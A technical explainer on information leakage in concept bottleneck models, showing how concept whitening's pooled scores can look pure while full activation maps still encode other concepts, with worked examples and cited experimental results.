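# Information leakage in concept bottleneck models: how a downstream head can recover concepts from supposedly pure bottleneck dimensions

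## Concept bottlenecks, concept scores and the meaning of purity

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a set of human-named concepts from its input and then predicts its final answer from those concepts. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate whether a photograph shows black wings or a pointed beak, then predict the species from those estimates. This design is meant to make the model interpretable, because a person can look at the concepts to see why it answered "crow". Information leakage, which undermines this aim, occurs when the internal values that represent a concept contain information beyond that concept, for instance when the "black wings" values also encode the shape of the beak. The network can then use the beak's shape to predict the species while the person believes it used only the wings.

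Models that first predict named attributes and then use them to recognise faces or animals existed by 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea for modern networks and gave it its name. They turn almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. They tested this on two datasets that much of the later work reuses. The first has 36,369 knee x-rays, where the concepts are ten graded findings, such as bone spurs, and the task is to predict the severity of osteoarthritis. The second has 11,788 bird photographs, where the concepts are 112 yes/no attributes and the task is to identify which of 200 species is shown. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. Their best bird CBM misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary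 network, and on the x-rays the CBMs did slightly better than the ordinary network.

### What the user reads and what the head receives

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes CBMs in general with three functions. The concept encoder g turns an input x into k concept representations, one per concept, each consisting of m numbers. The head f predicts the task label y from all of these representations. The scoring function s condenses each representation into a single concept score, which estimates how likely the concept is to be present. In the bird example, g processes the photograph, s gives "black wings" a score of 0.93, and f predicts the species.

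So the user reads s(g(x)), while the head receives g(x). The two are the same only when each representation is a single number and s is the identity function, which returns that number unchanged. The simplest CBMs work like this. In some of Koh and colleagues' bird models, the head instead receives a logit, which can be any real number, and the user reads the probability that the sigmoid, a fixed S-shaped function, computes from it. This difference is harmless because anyone can convert the probability back into the logit.

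A concept's score cannot be converted back into its representation when the representation is larger than a single number. Image networks typically slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of values showing how strongly it responded at each location. This grid is called an activation map, and the slot in the layer that produces it is called a channel. A designer can assign a whole channel to a concept, as Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) do in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. The representation of "black wings" is then an entire map of perhaps 7 by 7, or 49, values. To get a score, the designer pools the map, which means reducing it to one value, such as its average or maximum. Many different maps have the same average, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell which map the head received.

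### Three ways to train

Training data for a CBM consist of inputs x, true concept labels c and task labels y. Let Lc be the loss that penalises wrong concept scores and Ly the loss that penalises wrong task predictions, each summed over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes, which look like this in the notation above:

| Regime | The encoder g minimises | The head f minimises |
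|---|---|---|
| Independent | Lc(s(g(x)), c) | Ly(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Lc(s(g(x)), c) | Ly(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ Lc(s(g(x)), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

An independent head learns from the true concept labels and receives the encoder's output only at test time. A sequential head learns from the output of an encoder that has already finished training, so the task has no influence on the encoder. In joint training, the task loss also updates the encoder, so training favors any change to g(x) that improves the task prediction, whether or not the change relates to the concepts. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, it approaches the sequential regime.

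Independent training in its plain form also assumes that the head can be trained on true labels in place of the encoder's output. This works when each concept is a single number, but annotators don't supply "true" activation maps, so a head that takes maps as input has to learn from whatever the encoder puts into them.

A related choice is whether to pass the head soft concepts, which are real-valued confidences such as 0.93, or hard concepts, which are 0 or 1.

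### Tools for asking what a representation holds

The usual metric for a concept score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image that shows the concept has a higher score than a randomly chosen image that does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing an AUC requires one number per image, so it applies directly to a score but not to a map.

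To test what information a map or a vector contains, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that tries to predict a label from it. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the head uses it. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary bird networks and got about 9% of the concept labels wrong, while a CBM got about 3% wrong. They added that even with a good probe, it would be unclear how to change the network's representation of one concept alone.

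An intervention makes such a change by replacing a predicted concept with a chosen value, usually the true one, to see how the task prediction changes. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten findings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But supplying the true findings made predictions slightly worse in one joint model, which Koh and colleagues had trained with a very small λ of 0.01. Its head had adapted to values that no longer matched the concepts they were supposed to represent.

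Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the theoretical counterpart of the probe. It measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero when the two are independent. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If 200 species are equally common, identifying the species takes about 7.6 bits, and a yes/no attribute can supply at most one bit. A real number has no such limit, and a map of 49 real numbers can carry even more information.

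### Purity and the two kinds of leakage

If two concepts are statistically independent, a bottleneck dimension that represents the first should predict the first with an AUC near 1 and the second with an AUC near 0.5. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) apply this test in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Real concepts are rarely independent, however. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even a perfect "black wings" label predicts "black tail" better than chance. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) therefore compares how well a concept's representation and its true label predict the other concepts. By this standard, a dimension is pure if it predicts them no better than the label does.

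*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, uses the word differently, scoring purity by how far the best match for each true concept exceeds the second-best. Any comparison with true concepts requires true labels, and some CBMs train without them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a type whose concept names come from a language model and whose concept values imitate the similarity scores of CLIP, a network that compares images with text. Checking the purity of such a model requires labels from another source.

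Leakage is information in a concept's representation that the concept's true label does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga expresses its two kinds as inequalities. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ its representation and Y the task label.

- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation of one concept tells more about another concept than the true label would.
- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation tells more about the task label than the true label would.

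A dimension can be pure and still leak if the extra information it carries concerns the task and none of the other named concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. Training can encode information about the spread in the values for tumour grade. A clinician who then corrects the grade also alters that information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade. This leakage arises because the concept set is incomplete. The true labels of a complete set contain all the information the input provides about the task, or in symbols I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

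Ordinary CBM training does not prevent any of this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss requires a component to contain all the information about its concept, but does not require it to exclude other information. A component that encoded the entire input would satisfy the loss just as well.

People want pure dimensions so they can use them to explain a model's answers. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical model that answers "parrot" because it found a pointed beak and red plumage. If the head is a linear layer, it multiplies each dimension by a weight and adds up the results. Leakage can make these weights a misleading measure of each concept's importance. Suppose the head gives the "black wings" dimension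 a weight of 2 and the "pointed beak" dimension a weight of 1, so the wings look twice as important. If the wings dimension actually holds the wings label plus half of the beak label, the sum is 2 × wings + 2 × beak, and the two concepts matter equally.

### The first evidence

In April 2021, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues warned in *Is Disentanglement all you need?* that joint training lets "impurities" unrelated to the concepts through the bottleneck, so that nobody can tell which information the head is using. They argued this from the form of the loss and did not measure it. A month later, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues measured it in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*.

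Their main test shrinks the bottleneck to a single concept. They trained a separate x-ray model for each of the ten findings, with that finding as the only thing between image and severity grade. For comparison they used a "concept oracle", a head that learned from the true label of the finding and received the true label at test time too. If the bottleneck passed on the finding and nothing else, the model could hardly beat the oracle. These are the typical errors on the severity scale (root mean square, so lower is better):

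| Model | Best single finding | Worst single finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models had lower error than the oracle on every finding, mostly by a wide margin. The gap is most striking for the tenth finding, where the true label gives an error of 0.80 and the joint model's single number gives 0.44, almost as good as a joint model with all ten findings. That number must have contained considerable information about overall severity. This is task leakage, and it appeared at λ = 1, the setting Koh and colleagues chose for x-rays. The comparison covers only task error, so it doesn't show how well the number still tracked its own finding. The concept set was also incomplete by design, since it used one finding out of ten. All ten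 true labels together nearly determine the grade, with an oracle error of 0.16.

Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as performing about as well as the oracle, and they suggest that independent training may be the only way to get what CBMs are meant to provide. But the sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten findings, by up to 0.09, and tied on the tenth, while repeated training runs varied by less than 0.01. This small advantage hints that keeping the task out of the encoder's training does not stop leakage altogether.

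On the birds, they tested whether the models weight concepts in line with the true labels. They used Integrated Gradients, which assigns each concept a share of the credit for a prediction, and compared these shares with the oracle's. The agreement, measured as R² (where 1 is perfect), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. A user who ranked the joint model's concepts by importance would therefore learn little about which concepts actually indicate the species.

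Margeloiu and colleagues' last piece of evidence, from saliency maps, is weaker. These maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a similar mismatch. But independent models showed it too, so joint training cannot be the cause, and Margeloiu and colleagues doubt that existing saliency methods suit the purpose. The labels may partly explain the mismatch. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so an encoder can get the leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the body.

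In the x-ray test, each concept was one number, so the user could see everything the head received. However, the user could not tell from the number that it carried extra information. An activation map adds a second difficulty, because the user never sees most of what the head receives.

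## How concept whitening reduces an activation map to one score

Concept whitening (Chen et al., 2020) is a network layer that assigns whole activation maps to concepts. It replaces batch normalisation, a standard layer that subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Concept whitening also removes the correlations between channels, then rotates the result so that chosen channels respond to chosen concepts.

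Calling the resulting network a CBM is slightly loose, because the whitening layer does not reduce the number of channels. ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, has 512 channels at its 16th layer, and Chen and colleagues assigned at most nine of them to concepts at a time. The head also receives the remaining channels, which have no concept names. Here the concept encoder is everything up to and including the whitening layer, and the head is everything after it.

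Adding concept whitening to a trained network takes little extra training. Chen and colleagues took four networks already trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, replaced one normalisation layer in each with concept whitening, and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Whitening and rotation

It is easiest to start with a layer that outputs one number per channel. Let Z be a matrix of its outputs, with one row for each of the d channels and one column for each of the n images. Whitening computes

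ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ1ᵀ)

where μ contains the mean of each channel, and μ1ᵀ repeats it so that every column has it subtracted. The d by d matrix W mixes the channels and satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of every channel and the covariance of every pair. The covariance after whitening is WΣWᵀ, which works out to the identity matrix. Every channel then has variance 1, and no two channels are correlated.

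For example, suppose channels a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. ZCA whitening, which Chen and colleagues use, subtracts half of each channel from the other and scales the results by about 1.5, giving 1.49a − 0.75b and 1.49b − 0.75a.

Whitening causes a problem when the concepts themselves are correlated. For example, "airplane" and "sky" often occur together, so if a and b had matched the true labels for these concepts, the whitened channels could no longer match them. Chen and colleagues concede that full decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for such pairs, and suggest grouping related concepts and decorrelating only between groups.

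Whitening alone does not connect any channel to a concept. But if W whitens the data, so does QᵀW for any orthogonal matrix Q, which is a matrix that rotates or reflects the data without stretching it. This leaves the designer free to choose where the axes point. Chen and colleagues collect example images of each concept and look for the Q that maximises

Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

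where qⱼ, the j-th column of Q, is the axis for concept j. In other words, they turn axis j towards the average example of concept j while keeping all axes perpendicular. The two aims can conflict. If the average examples of two concepts are equally long vectors 60 degrees apart, the best pair of perpendicular axes misses each of them by 15 degrees.

The objective uses only positive examples. It rewards a high value on the "airplane" axis for pictures of airplanes, but no term penalises a high value on that axis for pictures of boats. Only the requirement that the axes be perpendicular discourages this.

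### Alternating between the task and the concepts

Training switches between two datasets. In the main experiments, the task was to recognise scenes in Places365, while the concept examples came from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Chen and colleagues cropped each object out of its photograph, so the scene photographs needed no concept labels. The procedure is:

1. Take a batch of scene photographs and update the layers before and after the whitening layer to reduce the task loss, with Q fixed.
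2. Update running averages of μ and W, which the finished network will use at test time.
3. After every 20th batch, take a batch of examples of each concept and update Q to increase the alignment objective, with everything else fixed.

An ordinary gradient step would leave Q slightly non-orthogonal and so undo the whitening. The update therefore uses the Cayley transform to multiply Q by another orthogonal matrix, which keeps Q orthogonal.

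The concept examples change only Q, whereas in all three training regimes of Koh and colleagues the concept loss trains the encoder. Here the convolutional filters learn from the task alone, and Q is then fitted to give each concept the best available direction among the features they produce. As in joint training, the task influences what those features contain.

### From vectors to maps

A convolutional layer outputs a map of h by w values for each of its d channels, so a batch of n images gives an array of size h × w × d × n. Chen and colleagues reshape this array into a matrix with d rows and h·w·n columns. Each column contains the d channel values at one location in one image. For example, a batch of 64 images with 7 by 7 maps gives 3,136 columns. The method whitens and rotates this matrix as before, then reshapes the result back into maps.

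After the reshaping, the covariance of two channels is an average over all locations in all images, and it compares the channels only at the same location. Decorrelation makes this covariance zero, which means that a high value in one channel does not, on average, go with a high or a low value in the other. A positive relationship in the top half of the images could cancel out a negative one in the bottom half.

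The layer also applies the same W and Q at every location. The "airplane" value in the top-left corner is therefore a weighted sum of the 512 values that the previous layers produced for that corner. After training, Chen and colleagues interpret the map as showing where the network detects the concept.

### Four ways to score a map

To align an axis, or to rank images by how strongly they show a concept, Chen and colleagues need one number per image. They tried four rules for getting it from the map. Take this invented 4 by 4 map, which has one strong response in the top-left corner:

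```
 6  -1   0  -1
-1   0  -1   2
-1  -1   0  -1
 0  -1  -1   1
```

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all 16 values | 0 |
| Max | Largest value | 6 |
| Positive mean | Average of 6, 2 and 1 | 3 |
| Max-pool mean | Largest value in each 2 by 2 block (6, 2, 0 and 1), then the average of these | 2.25 |

The mean misses the strong response because the many small negative values cancel it out. This matters for objects, which usually occupy one part of a picture. The mean works better for colours and textures, which spread across the whole map. Chen and colleagues chose the max-pool mean because it handles both kinds of concept. Late layers have small maps, so only a few blocks remain after pooling and the result is close to the maximum, while the larger maps in early layers leave many blocks and give a result more like the mean.

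They compared the rules on ResNet18 by the AUC of the resulting scores, with the whitening layer at either the 2nd or the 16th position:

| Concept and layer | Mean | Max | Positive mean | Max-pool mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Airplane", layer 2 | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| "Airplane", layer 16 | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| "Bed", layer 2 | 0.687 | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.692 |
| "Bed", layer 16 | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.906 |
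| "Person", layer 2 | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| "Person", layer 16 | 0.918 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.966 |

The max-pool mean is the best rule in only two of the six rows, but it is never more than 0.02 below the best. Each of the other rules is at least 0.07 below the best in at least one row. For "bed" at layer 16, switching from the mean to the max-pool mean raises the AUC from 0.853 to 0.906, and switching to the positive mean raises it to 0.924. The AUC therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the channel, and a different rule can make the same concept look more or less pure.

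The rule can also affect what the channel appears to represent. At layer 2, where the network cannot yet recognise whole objects, the top-scoring images for "bed" had warm colours when scored by the mean, but boundaries between colours when scored by the maximum. For "person", the mean favoured dense textures, while the max-pool mean favoured dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light.

### Three purity checks

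Chen and colleagues support their claim that the axes are pure with three measurements.

On test images, many pairs of channels were strongly correlated with batch normalisation, whereas with concept whitening the absolute correlations were close to zero at all seven layers plotted, from the 2nd to the 16th. In a separate study of skin lesions, many correlations in the ordinary network were close to 1, and whitening removed those as well. These results suggest that the implementation works, but they are expected, because whitening sets these correlations to zero on the training data by construction. Correlation also captures only linear relationships.

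*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* used AUC to measure how reliably images of a concept score higher on its axis than other images. The study trained networks on 14 of the 80 MS COCO object types, chosen at random and used seven at a time, and compared each type's images with images of the other 79. It also compared concept whitening with three methods for finding a concept in an already trained network. TCAV and IBD fit a linear classifier to find a direction for the concept, and the third method picks the single best filter. Concept whitening generally had the highest AUC across the eight layers tested. In the skin lesion study, it did better for "age under 20" but roughly tied with the others for "size at least 10 mm".

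This AUC measures how well an axis detects its own concept, which is a weaker property than purity as defined earlier. Suppose every airplane scores 3 on the "airplane" axis, every boat 2 and every chair 1. The AUC for "airplane" is 1, yet the same score separates boats from chairs without error. Ruling this out would require trying to predict the other concepts from the "airplane" score.

**Similarity between concepts.** The third measurement uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Chen and colleagues computed it for pairs of images that show different concepts, using layer 16 of ResNet18 and seven concepts. They also divided it by the similarity between images of the same concept, since a low value means less if all images are dissimilar:

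| Network | Average similarity between concepts | Average ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Batch normalisation with a concept loss | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The middle row is the closest to an ordinary CBM. In that network, an extra loss trained the first several channels to classify the concepts, but images of different concepts remained as similar as before. Chen and colleagues conclude that a network can distinguish concepts well without representing them in perpendicular directions, and that the separation comes from the whitening step.

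But the drop from 0.74 to 0.05 overstates the improvement. Dividing the first column by the second suggests that similarity within a concept also fell, from roughly 0.8 to 0.14, so even two pictures of airplanes are not very similar in the whitened space. The ratio in the second column is the fairer comparison, and whitening still does much better on it, at 0.35.

### What the later layers receive

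The whitening layer passes its full activation maps to the next layer, so the scoring rule does not affect the network's predictions. In ResNet18, layer 16 is followed by another convolution, whose filters combine values from neighbouring locations and from all 512 channels. If each map is 7 by 7, the head receives 25,088 numbers per image, while a user who follows seven concepts reads only seven scores.

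None of the three checks tests what could be decoded from a whole map. Mahinpei and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, after training a whitened network that passed all three checks even though its dimensions still revealed each other's concepts. Chen and colleagues' one measurement involving the head is an importance score, computed by shuffling an axis's values between images. It measures how much the head relies on the axis, not what the axis contains.

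Some later versions of concept whitening avoid the problem because they have no activation maps. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) whitens the feature vectors of a network that classifies crystals, so each axis is already a single number. A module in the software library PyC, *torch_concepts.nn.WhitenedEmbeddingToConcept*, also works on vectors and outputs only the axes assigned to concepts. A head attached to this module receives exactly the numbers the user can read, but it loses the unassigned axes, which Chen and colleagues' head can use.

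The versions for images keep the original way of reducing a map to one score. In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) organize 21 types of agricultural object into a hierarchy and encourage related types to have similar representations. They note that a map cannot directly measure how active a concept is, so they reduce it to one number with the max-pool mean.

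*Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) changes the scoring rule used for alignment. A second network estimates which part of the image shows a given concept, and the score is the average of the whitened values after everything outside that region is set to zero. On one of the paper's two datasets, this raised the average concept AUC from 74.8% with the whole image to 77.4%. The mask affects only the rotation, and the rest of the network still receives the complete whitened maps.

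*Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, by Barton, Le, Rudin and colleagues, also computes its concept scores from one activation per image, while its classifier works on the full maps. The researchers reserve a set of axes for each broad concept, such as "beak", and let the network discover sub-concepts for some of these axes. With 36 labelled bird attributes and the whitening layer at its seventh possible position in ResNet18, their average AUC was 0.82, against 0.67 for the original method. They attribute such gains to less leakage between concepts. But because the AUC is based on single activations, the improvement may not extend to the full maps that the classifier receives.

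## Why a map can encode other concepts while its score stays pure

A whitened network can pass all of Chen and colleagues' purity checks and still leak information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute this to information in the map that the score omits, and to the fact that uncorrelated channels can still be dependent. A map of four values can show both.

### How much the score leaves out

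Let A be the activation map for concept i, S(A) the score that a pooling rule computes from it, and Cⱼ the true label of another concept. The score depends on nothing except the map, so it cannot tell more about Cⱼ than the map does:

I(S(A); Cⱼ) ≤ I(A; Cⱼ)

This is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It says that no calculation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else. The size of the gap is itself a mutual information:

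I(A; Cⱼ) − I(S(A); Cⱼ) = I(A; Cⱼ | S(A))

The right-hand side is the information about concept j that the map adds for someone who already knows the score. A purity check on the score estimates I(S(A); Cⱼ) and does not limit this extra term. For example, if concepts i and j are independent and each appears in half of the images, the map for concept i can contain the full 1 bit about concept j even though a pure score contains 0 bits about it.

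A map can vary in most directions without changing its score. If a 7 by 7 map is scored by its average, adding any pattern whose 49 values sum to zero, such as +1 in one corner and −1 in another, leaves the score unchanged. These patterns span 48 of the map's 49 independent directions. Scoring by any other weighted sum of the values also leaves 48 directions free.

The nonlinear scoring rules also allow most of a map's values to change without changing the score. If the score is the maximum, the other 48 values can be anything below it. If the max-pool mean uses 2 by 2 blocks and skips the incomplete blocks at the edge, it depends only on the largest value in each of nine blocks, so small changes to the other 40 values don't affect it.

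### What whitening constrains

A small whitening layer might have eight channels, each with a 7 by 7 map. Whitening sets the eight channel variances to 1 and the 28 covariances between pairs of channels to 0, for a total of 36 conditions. But the layer outputs 8 × 49 = 392 values, and their covariance matrix has 392 × 393 / 2 = 77,028 distinct entries.

Of these entries, 1,764 compare values at the same location, and whitening constrains them only through the 36 averages over all locations. Whitening doesn't constrain the other 75,264 entries, which compare values at two different locations, such as the top left of one map and the bottom right of another.

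Whitening also cannot remove information from the layer as a whole. At each location, whitening and rotation together multiply the channel values by an invertible matrix, so anyone who has the matrix can recover the original values. Whitening can only change how information about each concept is distributed among the channels.

Even at a single location, removing correlation does not guarantee independence. Let channel a be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let channel b equal a². The product ab is a³, which equals a for these three values, so ab and a both average 0 and the covariance is 0. Yet a determines b exactly. The correlation is 0 despite this relationship because the best straight line through the points is flat.

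### A worked example with two concepts

Let c1 and c2 be two concepts, each 0 or 1 like independent tosses of a fair coin. Channel A, which the designer has assigned to c1, produces a 2 by 2 map. Every value starts at c1. If c2 = 1, the channel adds 0.5 to the left column and subtracts 0.5 from the right column. If c2 = 0, it does the reverse. Here are the four possible maps and their scores under Chen and colleagues' four rules:

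| c1 | c2 | Left column | Right column | Mean | Max | Positive mean | Max-pool mean | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

All four scores depend on c1 alone, because changing c2 only swaps the two columns and none of the rules depends on which column a value is in. (The max-pool mean equals the maximum here because the whole map is one block.) Each score therefore predicts c1 with an AUC of 1 and c2 with an AUC of 0.5, so it is pure even by the strict test of trying to predict the other concept from it.

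Now add a channel B, assigned to c2, whose map equals c2 everywhere. The product of A and B, averaged over all positions and images, is 1/4. Each channel averages 1/2, so the product of the averages is also 1/4 and the covariance is 0. The covariance is 0.25 in the left column, where A tends to be high when B is high, and −0.25 in the right column, so the two cancel out overall.

Whitening therefore has no correlation to remove. It subtracts 0.5 from both channels, multiplies A by about 1.41 and B by 2 to give them a variance of 1, and leaves the left-right pattern in place. The rotation step also has nothing to correct if the score is the mean. Images with c1 = 1 have a positive average on A and an average of zero on B, while images with c2 = 1 have an average of zero on A and a positive average on B, so the axes already satisfy the objective.

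The remaining check is the cosine similarity between images of different concepts. Centring each image's two channel means gives (c1 − ½, c2 − ½). Images of the first concept are at (½, ½) or (½, −½), and images of the second are at (½, ½) or (−½, ½). The four pairings have cosines of 1, 0, 0 and −1, which average to 0. Rescaling the channels as whitening does changes the middle two to ⅓ and −⅓, and the average is still 0. This is slightly better than the average of 0.05 in Chen and colleagues' real network.

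The example passes every check, but the last column of the table shows that c2 is easy to read from channel A. Subtracting A's right column from its left gives 1 when c2 = 1 and −1 when c2 = 0. I(S(A); c2) is therefore 0 while I(A; c2) is 1 bit, the largest gap possible for a yes/no concept. A convolutional layer can do this subtraction with just a filter that has the weights +1 and −1 side by side.

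### Why real maps contain such patterns

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every location, so for a channel to respond one way on the left and another way on the right, the network needs some information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) showed in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that ordinary image networks have this information.

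Researchers froze networks trained to classify photographs, then trained a single convolutional layer to turn the networks' activation maps into an image of horizontal position, dark on one side and bright on the other. With a 152-layer ResNet, the rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.93. When the same layer received the photograph directly, the correlation was 0.01. The ResNet's maps gave a correlation of 0.99 even for a completely black image, which contains no clue to position.

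Islam and colleagues attribute this mainly to zero-padding, the common practice of surrounding a map with zeros before applying a filter. Filters near the edge overlap these zeros and respond differently, and later layers carry the difference inwards. The experiment shows that the network contains the information needed for a left-right code without anyone having designed it in, but because it combined maps from five stages of the network, it does not show how much position information any one channel carries.

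Images also produce informative patterns in a map. An "airplane" map that peaks near the top of the picture suggests an airplane in the sky, while one that peaks near the bottom suggests an airplane on a runway, even though the maximum can be the same in both cases. A "black wings" map that is high wherever there are black feathers also traces the outline of the wings, which a later layer might use to predict whether the bird is flying. This happens even when the detector works correctly, because a map that shows where a concept appears necessarily contains information about location and shape.

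A third source is the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given value in a map. In deep networks it often covers most of the image, so the value at the wing's location can also depend on the head, the tail and the background. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, varied the receptive field in models trained on the bird photographs. Their models produce a map for each of the 112 concepts and score it by its maximum. After training on concepts alone, they froze the scores and trained a linear probe to predict the species:

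| Network | Receptive field | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The scores are functions of the maps, so by the data processing inequality, the maps contain at least as much information about species as the scores do. Some of this information is legitimate, since the concepts are supposed to help identify the species. For comparison, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on human annotations of individual photographs identified 37.5% of the birds. The ResNet50 scores thus contain far more than the attributes the annotators recorded, although the annotations are noisy and the comparison is rough.

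The decline down the table also has more than one cause. Small patches make the concepts harder to recognise, and changing the network may alter more than the receptive field. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of a mechanism and not as an exact breakdown.

Limiting the receptive field does not ensure that a map responds to its own concept. With the usual labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, BagNet-33's maps for body concepts peaked near the correct body part only 18% of the time. The maps for body, wing and tail concepts mostly responded to the head, which is very useful for recognising species. Training on labels for individual photographs instead raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

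Correlated labels encourage this behaviour, but they may not be the only cause. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) generated pictures with a triangle or a square, chosen independently, at each of several fixed positions. They searched for the pixel changes outside a concept's own region that most altered its predicted value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was at least 0.4 in every network they tested and above 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks were more sensitive even when the receptive field (the pixels that can affect a value) stayed the same size, so depth seems to influence how strongly those pixels affect the value.

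This search allowed pixel changes of any size, so the altered pictures could look unlike anything in the network's training data. The effect was much smaller when Raman and colleagues compared ordinary pictures that shared a concept's true value. The largest differences in the concept's predicted value averaged only 0.06, provided that training had included half of the possible concept combinations. But in the bird pictures, masking a concept's own body part changed its predicted value by 0.113 on average, and masking an unrelated part changed it by 0.107, so the prediction depends almost as much on other parts of the bird as on the right one.

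Raman and colleagues measured predicted concepts, not whole maps. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* compared the two directly by testing concept whitening on synthetic data, once with full maps and once with each map reduced to its max-pool mean. Probes found more impurity in the full maps, as the data processing inequality predicts. This indicates that trained networks do use some of a map's extra capacity to encode other concepts.

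### Why training leaves the patterns in place

The concept loss compares the score with the label, so any change to the map that leaves the score the same also leaves the loss the same. If the score is the average of a 7 by 7 map, the gradient of the concept loss changes the map along one direction and is exactly zero along the other 48. Training longer on the concepts or giving the concept loss a larger weight cannot change this.

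Almudévar and colleagues describe this in statistical terms. The concept loss encourages a representation Zᵢ to be sufficient for predicting concept i, but not to be minimal. A minimal representation would also satisfy I(Zᵢ; X | Cᵢ) = 0, meaning that it contains no information about the image X beyond the concept's true label Cᵢ. Channel A in the worked example is sufficient for c1 but far from minimal.

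Concept whitening does not change this, because its alignment step also uses only the score. Only the task loss depends on the rest of the map, and it favors whatever helps the head predict the right answer. If c2 helps with the task and no other channel provides it, encoding c2 in channel A can lower the task loss. If channel B already provides c2, a second copy in A may not lower the loss further, but no part of the objective penalises it.

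### Three kinds of access

How much the hidden information matters depends on what the head receives.

In some models, including the PyC version of concept whitening, the head receives the same pooled number that the user reads. A head that gets only the mean of channel A can recover c1 but gets no information about c2, because pooling discards the left-right pattern. The gap I(A; Cⱼ | S(A)) still exists inside the network, but the head can't access it, so any leakage must be in the pooled number itself.

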